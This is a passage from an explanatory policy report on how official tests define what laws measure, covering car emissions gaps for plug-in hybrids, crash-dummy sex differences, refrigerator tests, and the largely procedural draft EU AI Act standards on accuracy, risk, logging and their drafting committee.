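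The meters have since produced those data, which show a larger gap than the drivers' records. Díaz and colleagues analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars and found that real emissions exceeded official values by 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those from 2023. On Spritmonitor.de, the gap for the same years was only 11 to 12 percent, probably because the website attracts private owners and misses most company cars. The meter data are not a random sample and cover 42 percent of the 2021 cars but only 13 percent of the 2023 cars, so the one-point increase is less certain than the overall level. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a study from the European Commission's research centre, also uses meter data, from 7.7 million cars. Díaz and colleagues weight their results by the number of cars registered, but the centre does not. Díaz and colleagues calculate that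 the centre's method gives a gap less than one point higher than theirs for 2021 and 2022, but between 22 and 23 percent instead of 19 for 2023.

| Cars registered in | Official test | Source of real-use data | Gap, petrol and diesel cars including ordinary hybrids | Gap, plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 4% | |
| 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 37% | |
| 2021 | WLTP | On-board meters | 18% | 265% |
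| 2022 | WLTP | On-board meters | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | WLTP | On-board meters | 19% | 401% |

The gap between official and real emissions weakens the law that depends on the test. Official average emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 percent. Without electric cars, official emissions fell by 16 percent and real emissions by 1 percent, so almost all of the real improvement came from people buying electric cars. The European Commission accepts that the CO2 targets are only as effective as the test values are representative.

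### Plug-in hybrids and an assumption about charging

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery is empty. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes, but it cannot observe how often owners will charge the car. Regulators therefore assume a share of electric driving, called the *utility factor*, which rises with the car's electric range. The official value is a weighted average:

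official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

The blogger LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on petrol. From the same laboratory measurements, its official value is 40 g/km if the utility factor is 75 percent and 120 g/km if it is 25 percent.

The official factors were far too high. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) found that regulators assumed about 84 percent electric driving, while the meters showed about 27 percent, according to Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds*. Infrequent charging is the main reason, but T&E also found that engines often switch on during supposedly electric driving.

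The gap is larger for newer cars. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports meter data from 220,000 cars registered in 2024. These cars emitted 145 g/km on average, against 24 g/km in the official test. Conventional cars emitted 169 g/km, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 percent less. Official emissions had fallen by about 15 percent in a year while real emissions rose by 5 percent. Longer electric ranges probably explain part of the difference, because a longer range raises the share of electric driving assumed in the formula, whether or not owners charge their cars more. T&E campaigns for electric cars, but its figure for the 2023 gap, 386 percent, is close to the ICCT's 401 percent.

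These numbers are worth a great deal of money to carmakers. According to LeRaffl, the EU-wide target for 2025 to 2029 is 93.6 g/km, and a carmaker that exceeds its own target pays €95 per excess gram for every new car it registered that year. Before adjustments for individual companies, a plug-in hybrid rated at 24 g/km offsets a petrol car rated at 163 g/km. If the hybrid were rated at 145 g/km, the carmaker would need a cleaner car to offset the hybrid.

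newmobility.news (2026) reports an ICCT estimate that the gap amounts to about 100 million tonnes of uncounted CO2 for the plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2025. The calculation multiplies a gap of 99 g/km by 840,000 cars a year and 240,000 km per car. It therefore covers the cars' whole lifetimes, and most of that CO2 has yet to reach the air.

Changing the utility factor requires only different numbers in a formula, not new laboratory equipment. Researchers had documented the problem by 2020, and the EU scheduled two corrections. According to T&E, the first applied from 2025 to newly registered models and from 2026 to existing ones, and the second was due in 2027 or 2028. The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, and two partner institutes found that the corrections would narrow the gap significantly but not close it.

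The second correction was to start on 29 November 2026 for newly approved models. One day earlier, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, quotes the Commission as saying that the delay gives manufacturers "temporary short-term flexibility" to invest in better vehicles and encourages longer electric ranges. The Commission also wants to keep the calculation consistent and save carmakers paperwork, according to Potter in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. The Commission promises that regular updates based on real driving data will begin in 2030.

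The argument about range has some logic, since a driver with 80 km of battery range can cover most daily trips without petrol. But T&E found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 5 percent more than those from 2021, even though their average electric range had grown by 25 percent. These figures include cars with shorter ranges, so they do not show how the 80 km models perform. The proposal still needs approval, and LeRaffl expects a committee of member states to vote on it on 8 December 2026.

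This gap comes from an unrepresentative assumption and can arise without any cheating. The assumption also rewards carmakers for adding range that owners may not use. Regulators know the size of the error from readings from millions of meters, and they already have the formula to correct it. The remaining obstacle is that the correction would raise carmakers' official emissions while the limits stay the same.

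### Crash dummies and the average man

American law requires vehicle safety standards that protect people against unreasonable risk of death or injury. For frontal crashes, the standard FMVSS 208 turns this requirement into measurements on a crash dummy, such as head acceleration and chest compression, each with a limit. The dummy's body is therefore one of the test conditions, since a seat belt that restrains one body well may put force on another in the wrong place.

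The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used crash dummies since the 1970s. According to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), engineers first built a dummy of a midsize man, then scaled the design down to a small woman and up to a large man. The standard male dummy is about 175 cm tall and weighs 78 kg.

Cars are no longer tested only with male dummies. Certain vehicles must also pass frontal tests with a small female dummy (Federal Register, 2025). According to Dealership Guy (2025), a car industry news outlet, this dummy was added in the early 2000s and is 4 feet 11 inches (150 cm) tall and weighs 108 pounds (49 kg). Only about 5 percent of women are that small. The dummy is also essentially a scaled-down man and lacks, for example, the rounder female pelvis, which holds a lap belt differently.

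NHTSA used national records of real crashes from 1975 to 2019 to compare men's and women's risk of dying in physically similar crashes. Women's risk was 18.3 percent higher than men's in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, but only 6.3 percent higher in those from 2010 to 2020. For model years 2015 to 2020, NHTSA estimates the difference at 2.9 percent.

The difference is larger for injuries. NHTSA fitted 150 statistical models to nationally representative samples of police-reported crashes from 2000 to 2015 and 2017 to 2022, with one model for each combination of injury and crash type it examined. The models adjusted for factors such as seat belts and seating position. Women had a significantly higher risk in 26 percent of the models, far more than chance would produce. In frontal crashes, their risk of a moderate or worse injury was 46 percent higher than men's, and for the foot and ankle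 it was 128 percent higher. These percentages may be somewhat high because the models estimate odds, which can exaggerate differences in risk when an injury is common. NHTSA found no statistically significant difference for serious injuries to the head, neck or chest.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the dummy, because men and women drive different cars and have different crashes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, found in 2021 that much of the difference in injuries disappeared when they compared similar crashes, though women still suffered more leg injuries. The fatality gap also shrank in newer cars, even without an average-sized female dummy. The small female dummy, which entered the tests before those cars came out, may have contributed, but so may better airbags and seat belts that limit the force on the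 chest.

NHTSA found no significant association between height and risk for 86 percent of the injuries studied. If women's higher risk comes mainly from differences in anatomy, a dummy that is simply shorter will miss much of that risk.

Svensson (2026) took a more direct approach in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, putting dummies of an average woman and an average man through 16 km/h rear impacts in two seats, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Crash records had already shown that each seat protected women's and men's necks to different degrees. The two dummies responded noticeably differently, and Svensson concluded that results from one sex cannot predict the response of the other. Two seats are a small sample, but the experiment addresses whiplash, the most common disabling injury to car occupants. Injury scales usually class whiplash as minor, so NHTSA's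 figures for moderate and worse injuries would largely exclude it.

Some carmakers have also deliberately optimised for crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute began a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars, and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some makers had reinforced only the side they expected the institute to test.

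A more realistic female dummy, the THOR-05F, whose shape and crash response are based on data from female bodies, has been slow to arrive. A congressional committee complained in its report on the 2022 budget that NHTSA had been working on advanced dummies for almost 15 years. Part of the delay was technical. In rear-seat tests, the dummy's chest broke and its sensors failed, so engineers had to redesign it. They also had to show that different copies give similar readings in different laboratories, the same reproducibility problem that complicated the vacuum cleaner case.

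The US government released the female dummy's design in November 2025, and carmakers can now buy the dummy. But the US Department of Transportation says that NHTSA must publish a final rule before it considers the dummy for compliance tests. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reports that the dummy is not expected to be used in new-car safety testing before 2027 or 2028. Even the advanced male dummy, which NHTSA proposed in 2023, is unfinished. In a letter carried by Targeted News Service on 4 December 2026, Humanetics, the main dummy manufacturer, asked for more time to comment on the specifications for the male dummy's face.

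The THOR-05F still represents a very small woman. NHTSA is collecting data on average-sized women, but both female dummies it is developing are the small size. The United Nations rules that Europe and many other countries apply are similar. The frontal test in Regulation 94 uses average male dummies in both front seats, while the one in Regulation 137 puts a small female dummy in the passenger seat. A UN working group is examining more equal protection, but Svensson wrote in 2026 that the average man still represents the average adult in both regulatory and consumer tests.

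### Refrigerators, where the test came close

In the American refrigerator test, the laboratory keeps the door shut throughout, puts no fresh food inside and heats the room to about 32 °C. Engineers chose the hot room to make up for the missing door openings and warm groceries, since all three make the compressor work harder.

The substitution works fairly well. In the early 1990s, Alan Meier and Richard Jansky of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory compared the measured electricity use of 209 refrigerators in homes with the figures on their labels. On average, the refrigerators used roughly 15 percent less than the labels stated. Greenblatt and colleagues (2013) later compiled measurements from nearly 1,500 refrigerators and related the remaining differences to household and climate characteristics.

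An average error of 15 percent is not much smaller than the WLTP's 19 percent for ordinary cars, but it favours the buyer. A refrigerator's consumption is also easier to predict, because it runs day and night and uses most of its electricity to remove heat that leaks through the walls, which owners can do little to change. A plug-in hybrid's emissions, by contrast, depend mainly on whether the owner plugs it in.

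The refrigerator test also shows that a good test need not imitate real use. The EU courts in the Dyson case required conditions as close as possible to actual use, but the American laboratory chose artificial conditions that are easy to repeat. Field measurements confirmed that the total came out about right, and without them nobody could have known that the test was a good one.

It was vulnerable to cheating and to changes in the product. In 2010, the Australian consumer group Choice found that two LG refrigerators, rated under a similar laboratory test, switched to an energy-saving mode when room conditions resembled those of the test. LG agreed to compensate the owners. In the United States, automatic ice makers became common while the test still left out the energy they use to make ice. The Department of Energy then added a fixed 84 kWh a year to the rating of any refrigerator with an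 ice maker. In 2021, after better data showed that households use much less ice than it had assumed, the department cut the figure to 28 kWh.

Like the correction for plug-in hybrids, this one replaces an assumption about users with a better number. But the department timed the lower figure to take effect with the next revision of the efficiency limits, so that it could adjust the limits to match and no model would pass or fail only because the calculation had changed.

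## What the AI Act standards measure and what they leave open

The official tests for cladding, cars and crash dummies were specific. A wall failed if it got 600 °C hotter within 15 minutes, and the standard male dummy weighed 78 kg. The AI Act standards that CEN and CENELEC have published so far, mostly as drafts, contain few such specifics. Under them, a company chooses a measurement, justifies the choice and keeps records. If the finished standards do the same, the claim that a standard's measurement definition becomes the rule would be doubtful for AI, because the standards may not contain a definition.

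### What the published texts fix

EN 18286, the only standard with legal effect under the Act so far, covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for designing, checking and monitoring its AI. In the October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the provider decides which AI systems the procedures cover and where their boundaries lie, taking into account the law and each system's purpose. Quality objectives must be measurable, but the provider sets them. The provider may also meet the Act's requirements with its own methods, and the draft's example is a maker of fall detectors that relies on its own technical solution. CEN may have changed the wording for the final version, but error rates would not belong in a management standard.

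The draft European Standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is closer to measurement. Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a provider identifies hazards, estimates the risks, tests the system, reduces the risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must set objective criteria for that judgement, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A maker of hiring software could tolerate one wrongful rejection per hundred applicants, or one per thousand, as long as it followed the prescribed process for setting the limit.

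The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), is more concrete. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers use a table of possible harms to work out how much they must be able to trace. If a harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep its logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. For remote face recognition, the records must cover the period of use, the database searched, the input data and the people who reviewed the result. Without logs it would be hard to find out later how often a system was wrong in use, although these rules don't themselves measure accuracy.

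A third draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. Its contents page, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on the time a person has to react and on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The clause on reaction time is in a chapter on risk management, so providers will probably derive the time from their own risk scenarios instead of taking a fixed number of seconds from the standard.

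The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*), looks most like a conventional test standard. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal. It covers attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs slightly altered to make the system fail). One clause concerns assumptions about what the attacker knows. These are a test condition, because an attacker who can inspect a model's inner workings has more ways to fool it than one who can only send it queries.

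The same draft's "Acceptance criteria" clause begins on the same page as four other headings, so it is too short to contain a threshold for each kind of attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may also use an alternative and justify it in its documentation.

| Draft | What it fixes | What it leaves to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286, October 2025 draft) | The procedures and records a company needs | Quality objectives and technical methods |
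| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Which harms count, and the steps for dealing with them | The acceptable level of risk |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | What the logs must make possible | Which events to record, within set rules |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | Categories of oversight, and testing for automation bias | Which measures suit each risk |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Types of attack and types of test | Which attacks are relevant to the system |

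JTC 21, the joint committee, is also preparing standards on bias and on data quality. These will matter for measurement because Article 10 of the Act requires test data to suit the system's purpose but doesn't specify how to check this.

The committee first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document, prEN 18229-2, but they are now Parts 4 and 5, and prEN 18229-2 is a document on transparency. DIN, Germany's standards body, opened its projects for accuracy and robustness only on 4 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* described the original document as a set of "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements for all sectors, with a method for adapting them to particular uses. The short scope of Part 4 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and says the document is not specific to any sector.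 It no longer mentions a method for adapting the requirements, though so short a summary may omit it.

### Melanoma and the "appropriate" level of accuracy

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that an accuracy standard would have to address: which metrics to select, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data and where to set the acceptance threshold. Its example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. Such software would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

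Suppose 10,000 people use the software and 20 of them have melanoma. The table compares three invented systems. System A labels everyone "no melanoma". System B flags people even when their estimated probability of melanoma is low, and System C flags them only when it is fairly high.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 20 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Healthy people flagged, of 9,980 | 0 | 499 | 10 |
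| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.80% | 94.99% | 99.82% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have melanoma) | nobody flagged | 3.5% | 55% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of recall and the share of healthy people cleared) | 50% | 92.5% | 80% |

**Selecting metrics.** System A fails in the same way as the hiring program that rejects every applicant, yet it is more accurate than System B, which finds 18 of the 20 melanomas. System B ranks first on balanced accuracy, and System A ranks last.

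Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their example from news coverage of an app said to be 99.8 percent accurate in ruling out cancer. If that figure is the share of "no melanoma" answers that are right, System A also scores 99.8 percent. The app may be very good, but we can't tell from this number alone.

In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission defines accuracy as the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. System A would therefore fail however high its statistical accuracy, because it was supposed to detect melanoma and never does. The definition is less helpful for choosing between Systems B and C.

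**Balancing them.** System B misses two melanomas and sends 499 healthy people to a doctor. System C misses eight and sends ten. One way to compare them is to decide that a missed melanoma is as bad as some number *U* of needless referrals:

harm from System B = 499 + 2*U*

harm from System C = 10 + 8*U*

System B does less harm only if *U* is greater than 81.5. We can't derive *U* mathematically, because it depends on how much weight people give to a patient's life, to anxiety and to doctors' time. Some philosophers deny that such things have a common scale.

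Developers often hide this decision inside a combined metric such as the F-score:

*F* = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives more weight to recall, so a company worried about missed cancers might choose β = 2, a common value. System C would then score 0.59 and System B only 0.15. System B overtakes System C only when β exceeds about 7. An auditor who reads that the company "weighted recall more heavily" could easily miss that the higher-scoring system overlooks eight of the 20 melanomas. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting metrics separately. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for particular groups of people, but it has no explicit rule against merging metrics.

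**Measuring on representative data.** Suppose a company tests System B at a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have melanoma. If the software recognises patients with and without melanoma at the same rates as before, it finds 1,800 melanomas and wrongly flags 400 patients. Its precision rises from 3.5 to 82 percent. The company could truthfully advertise this figure to family doctors, even though their patients rarely have melanoma and most of the alarms they see would be false.

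Small test sets also make results uncertain. If software finds 18 of 20 melanomas, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 68 to 99 percent. If only two of the 20 patients have dark skin, the test provides almost no information about how well the software works for people like them. Developers try to keep groups in proportion when they divide their data into training and test sets. To balance age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis at once, they need either a very large dataset or a compromise that can hide poor results for a combination such as older Black women.

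The unit used to split the data also affects the test result. If a developer has several pictures of each patient and splits the data by picture, the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient gives a better estimate of how the software will perform on new patients.

**Setting thresholds.** An obvious threshold is the performance of a human doctor, which could mean the average dermatologist or the best one. The threshold also depends on the software's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the software would have to outperform dermatologists if it replaced their yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, while a lower level might be enough if it only supplemented visits to a family doctor.

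The effect of the threshold also depends on the other choices. With a recall of 90 percent, System B passes a threshold of 80 percent, but it fails if the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach 80, because that end is at 68. A standard that set the threshold without specifying how to treat uncertainty would allow either result.

### Benchmarks without official status

Another source of measurement definitions is the benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage under Article 15(2) of the Act. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks or what form they might take.

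*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) discusses benchmarks that researchers already have, including RobustBench, which compares how models withstand deliberate manipulation, and WILDS, which tests models on data that differ from their training data. The Act doesn't specify what makes a benchmark appropriate or who should maintain it. Maintenance would be a real burden because a benchmark can become obsolete within months.

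An official benchmark would not by itself give companies a presumption of conformity. But any benchmark, official or not, could become the usual test if assessors came to expect it.

### Robustness against what

Robustness has the same problem as accuracy, and its definition is also too broad for any laboratory to test in full. A technical report from ISO and IEC, which the European bodies have adopted, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Tamponi and colleagues therefore split the question into which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand.

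Which metric should stay stable depends on which errors matter. For a filter that selects harmless videos for children, it is better to exclude some harmless videos than to let a harmful one through, so precision matters most. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alarms and care more about recall.

For the disturbances, they compare two earlier studies of medical imaging. In one, researchers used six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths, to attack software that recognises kidney cancer in tissue samples. In the other, researchers trained software to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. The US patients were different and many had other lung problems, but nobody was trying to trick the software.

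Both studies measured, before and after a disturbance, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Only the test conditions differed, so the two results mean different things. Software that performs well on American patients could still fail when someone alters a few pixels. A standard that prescribed this metric for all medical imaging but let providers choose the disturbance would make results look comparable when they are not.

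### Risk as a calculation

The risk management draft adopts the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things, and that these meanings give different results for the same system.

The probability of harm depends on how the event is defined. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations and holds ten million conversations a year, the probability of harm is 0.0001 percent per conversation, but the probability of at least one case during the year is above 99.99 percent. Both numbers are correct, and a provider that wants its risk to look small will prefer the per-conversation figure.

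Rare harms are also easy to overlook. If a company tests 300 conversations and sees no dangerous advice, it can estimate the rate as zero, although the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rewards companies for collecting little data. They use the term "risk hacking" for the general problem of providers picking whichever interpretation gives them a lower risk.

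Severity has to be measured in some unit. Money works for damage to property, and an EU court once awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had transferred unlawfully. But free speech and a fair trial are hard to price, and the Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by seriousness instead.

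Risk is usually calculated by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm with severity 100,000 then gives a risk of 0.1, while a one-in-ten chance of a harm with severity 2 gives 0.2, so the minor but more likely harm ranks as the greater risk. A regulator who looks at severity first, and considers probability only for serious harms, would rank the severe harm higher. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies this severity-first approach, because it bans some uses of AI for the severity of their effects, almost regardless of probability.

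The October 2025 quality management draft does not require providers to express the severity of a harm as a number. For harms to fundamental rights, they have to consider, among other things, how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone and whether children are at risk. The list is useful but contains no formula, so two honest companies could assess the same software and disagree about whether its risk is acceptable.

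### Who chooses when the standard doesn't

The shortage of numbers in the standards seems deliberate, and it is the best evidence that they will not settle what the AI Act means in practice. A proposed international specification on evaluating AI quality, which BSI put out for comment, omits exact metrics and thresholds because they vary with the nature of each system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European accuracy standard to support procedures and leave the key choices to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. They say that European standards committees typically avoid hard value judgements, and they think uniform metrics or thresholds could not work across all high-risk uses.

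If they are right, the rule will instead come from whoever assesses the system. A hiring software company that assesses itself would use its own measurement definition until an authority objected. Where a notified body does the assessment, its usual practice could become the rule. An assessor that has insisted on a recall of 90 percent from one face recognition company will find it awkward to accept 80 percent from the next. Such a threshold could bind companies without appearing in any public document. This is a guess about how assessors will behave, and there will be little practice to check it against before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

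The law gives reason to doubt that the accuracy standard can stay purely procedural. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a quality management system, so a list of procedures fits it well. Article 15, however, requires a result, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the accuracy standard only sets out how to choose and justify a threshold, authorities would have to presume that a system's accuracy is appropriate because the provider followed the steps, even though the provider picked the number itself. According to Tamponi and colleagues, assessors check draft harmonised standards for clear mandatory parts that leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission's request also calls for verifiable specifications and testing procedures. A standard that left every choice to the provider might therefore fail the assessment.

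There is disagreement about how much detail a standard should contain, and for whom. Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to define families of tests, and separate profiles for each field to add metrics, operating conditions and thresholds. A profile for software that sorts patients by urgency could require a minimum recall at stated rates of disease and reliable confidence estimates for different groups of patients. A railway profile could use the same tests with different thresholds, so laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise.

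In a 2024 report that Tamponi and colleagues examine, the Commission's research centre instead favours a small number of general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It expects the general standards to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider that hardly feasible. They would link general standards to detailed ones for each domain and add a public collection of current test methods. Companies could propose additions to this collection between official revisions.

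Bisconti and Galisai make the stronger argument about thresholds, but their sectors may be too broad. Two melanoma programs in the same hospital can need different thresholds if one replaces a specialist and the other helps a family doctor. The kidney and tuberculosis programs are both medical imaging, yet they needed different robustness tests. A profile would have to cover a particular use, and the Act's list of high-risk uses ranges from education to law enforcement. The committee has not even finished its general standards. It is preparing two technical reports on particular tasks, computer vision and language processing, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that such documents will give explicit guidance on value judgements.

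The claim may therefore hold in some fields but not others. Medicine has established ways to measure a diagnostic test, and a profile could adopt them fairly soon. In hiring, a correct answer is harder to define because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### Definitions that bind without a number

Even a standard without thresholds has to define its terms, and those definitions determine what a provider has to examine, which in effect sets the system boundary.

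The definition of "harm", for example, changed while the committee was drafting. In the October 2025 quality management draft, damage to property or the environment counted as harm in its own right. In the May 2026 logging draft, it counts only when it can injure people's health or interfere with their fundamental rights. Each draft took its wording from the risk management standard as it stood at the time. Suppose an AI system that controls a chemical plant could let solvent leak into a remote lake and kill the fish. The provider would have to manage that risk under the older definition, but could leave it out under the newer one unless the leak also endangered people or their rights.

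The newer wording is closer to the Act's risk management rules, which concern health, safety and fundamental rights. But the Act's first article also names environmental protection as a goal, and its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to the environment. A company might therefore have to report a leak that its risk assessment never had to consider.

"Intended purpose" may be the most powerful definition, and the provider supplies its content. Under the Act and the drafts, it means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A company can narrow the test by stating that its melanoma software is only for adults with light skin. If it advertises results for everyone, it widens the purpose again and needs evidence for everyone. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes intentional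 misuse under the risk management draft. A warning in the instructions may therefore not be enough if parents are likely to use the software on their children.

The cybersecurity draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI. It does not cover the conventional security that should stop someone with a stolen employee password from copying the model from an ordinary server. A company can therefore pass every test in the draft and still have a badly protected server. It would need other standards to address that. A binding annex lists the AI-specific assets that the standard covers, so the committee that wrote the list helps decide what a company has to protect.

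The risk management draft expects providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as currently and generally accepted good practice. This need not include research that is still experimental, although the phrase ordinarily suggests the newest methods. A provider can therefore probably keep using an accepted test after researchers publish a better one, until the better one becomes common practice.

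## Who writes and approves the AI Act standards

The definition of "harm" in the draft AI Act standards comes from JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Its experts draft the standards, national standards bodies vote on them, and the European Commission decides whether they gain legal force.

### How a definition of risk became official

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in ten areas, including quality management. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation.

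The companies' proposal failed largely because ISO/IEC 42001 uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation. If hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants, the employer risks lawsuits and bad publicity, which it might weigh against the money the software saves. Under the AI Act, the relevant risk is the harm to the applicants.

Experts in a JTC 21 working group speak for themselves, not for their countries, and try to reach consensus. In this case, a dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year before the experts agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. The Commission, too, rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of its concept of risk.

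Each national standards body has a *mirror committee* of experts from its own country that decides the national position on JTC 21's drafts. When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national body. The national bodies also vote on the draft. Normally JTC 21 then revises the text and the national bodies vote again in the Formal Vote. Larger countries' votes carry more weight.

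The European Commission reviews the adopted standard before citing it in the Official Journal. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it checks whether tests are reproducible and whether the standard avoids interpreting the law. The second criterion will be hard to meet for accuracy, because choosing a metric for "appropriate" accuracy means interpreting the word "appropriate".

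According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. The standard took almost three years and five months to go from the Commission's request to legal effect.

| Step | Who acts | Quality management standard |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | 22 May 2023 |
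| Drafting | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | Start delayed by more than a year |
| Public enquiry | Anyone interested comments, national bodies vote | Autumn 2025 |
| Adoption | National bodies | 12 July 2026 |
| Review and citation | Commission | Legal effect from 14 October 2026 |

Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

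Under a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide to accept a Commission request for a standard, or to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. The change mattered most for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards organisation, where companies are members and can vote directly. In CEN and CENELEC, national bodies already held the votes. The amendment doesn't restrict who drafts the text, and a multinational company can still join the national bodies of several countries.

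### A shorter procedure for late standards

CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure in October 2025 because the AI standards were running late. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC also allowed a standard to skip the Formal Vote if the public enquiry result is positive.

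National bodies still vote once under this procedure, at the enquiry, but they don't vote on the text after it is revised in response to comments. For example, a consumer group might notice during the enquiry that a test for bias in hiring software ignores applicants who need a screen reader. Ordinarily, JTC 21 could correct the test before the Formal Vote. If it skips that vote, it will deal with the comment in the next version of the standard. The Commission could refuse to cite the uncorrected version, but if it does cite that version, companies may build their testing around the flawed method before the correction is published.

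CEN-CENELEC call the change "exceptional and temporary" and promise that JTC 21 will start on the next versions immediately after publication. They also say they consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. But choosing only experts who were already active favours organisations that can afford to keep someone on the committee.

### Who sits on the committee

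Who employs the experts matters more for JTC 21 than for a committee standardising screw threads, because JTC 21 has to consider questions such as how much bias is acceptable as well as technical ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions to standards bodies. *Standardised bias?*, an academic commentary, describes the resulting dilemma, in which standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide such questions themselves, but consensus among groups with conflicting interests may be impossible.

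CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others clearly described as taking part. With a few added from other online sources, it found 143 people.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
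| Civil society organisations | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55 percent of the experts in JTC 21. In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority, but it later cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to the experts in March 2025. The Commission says the responses show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

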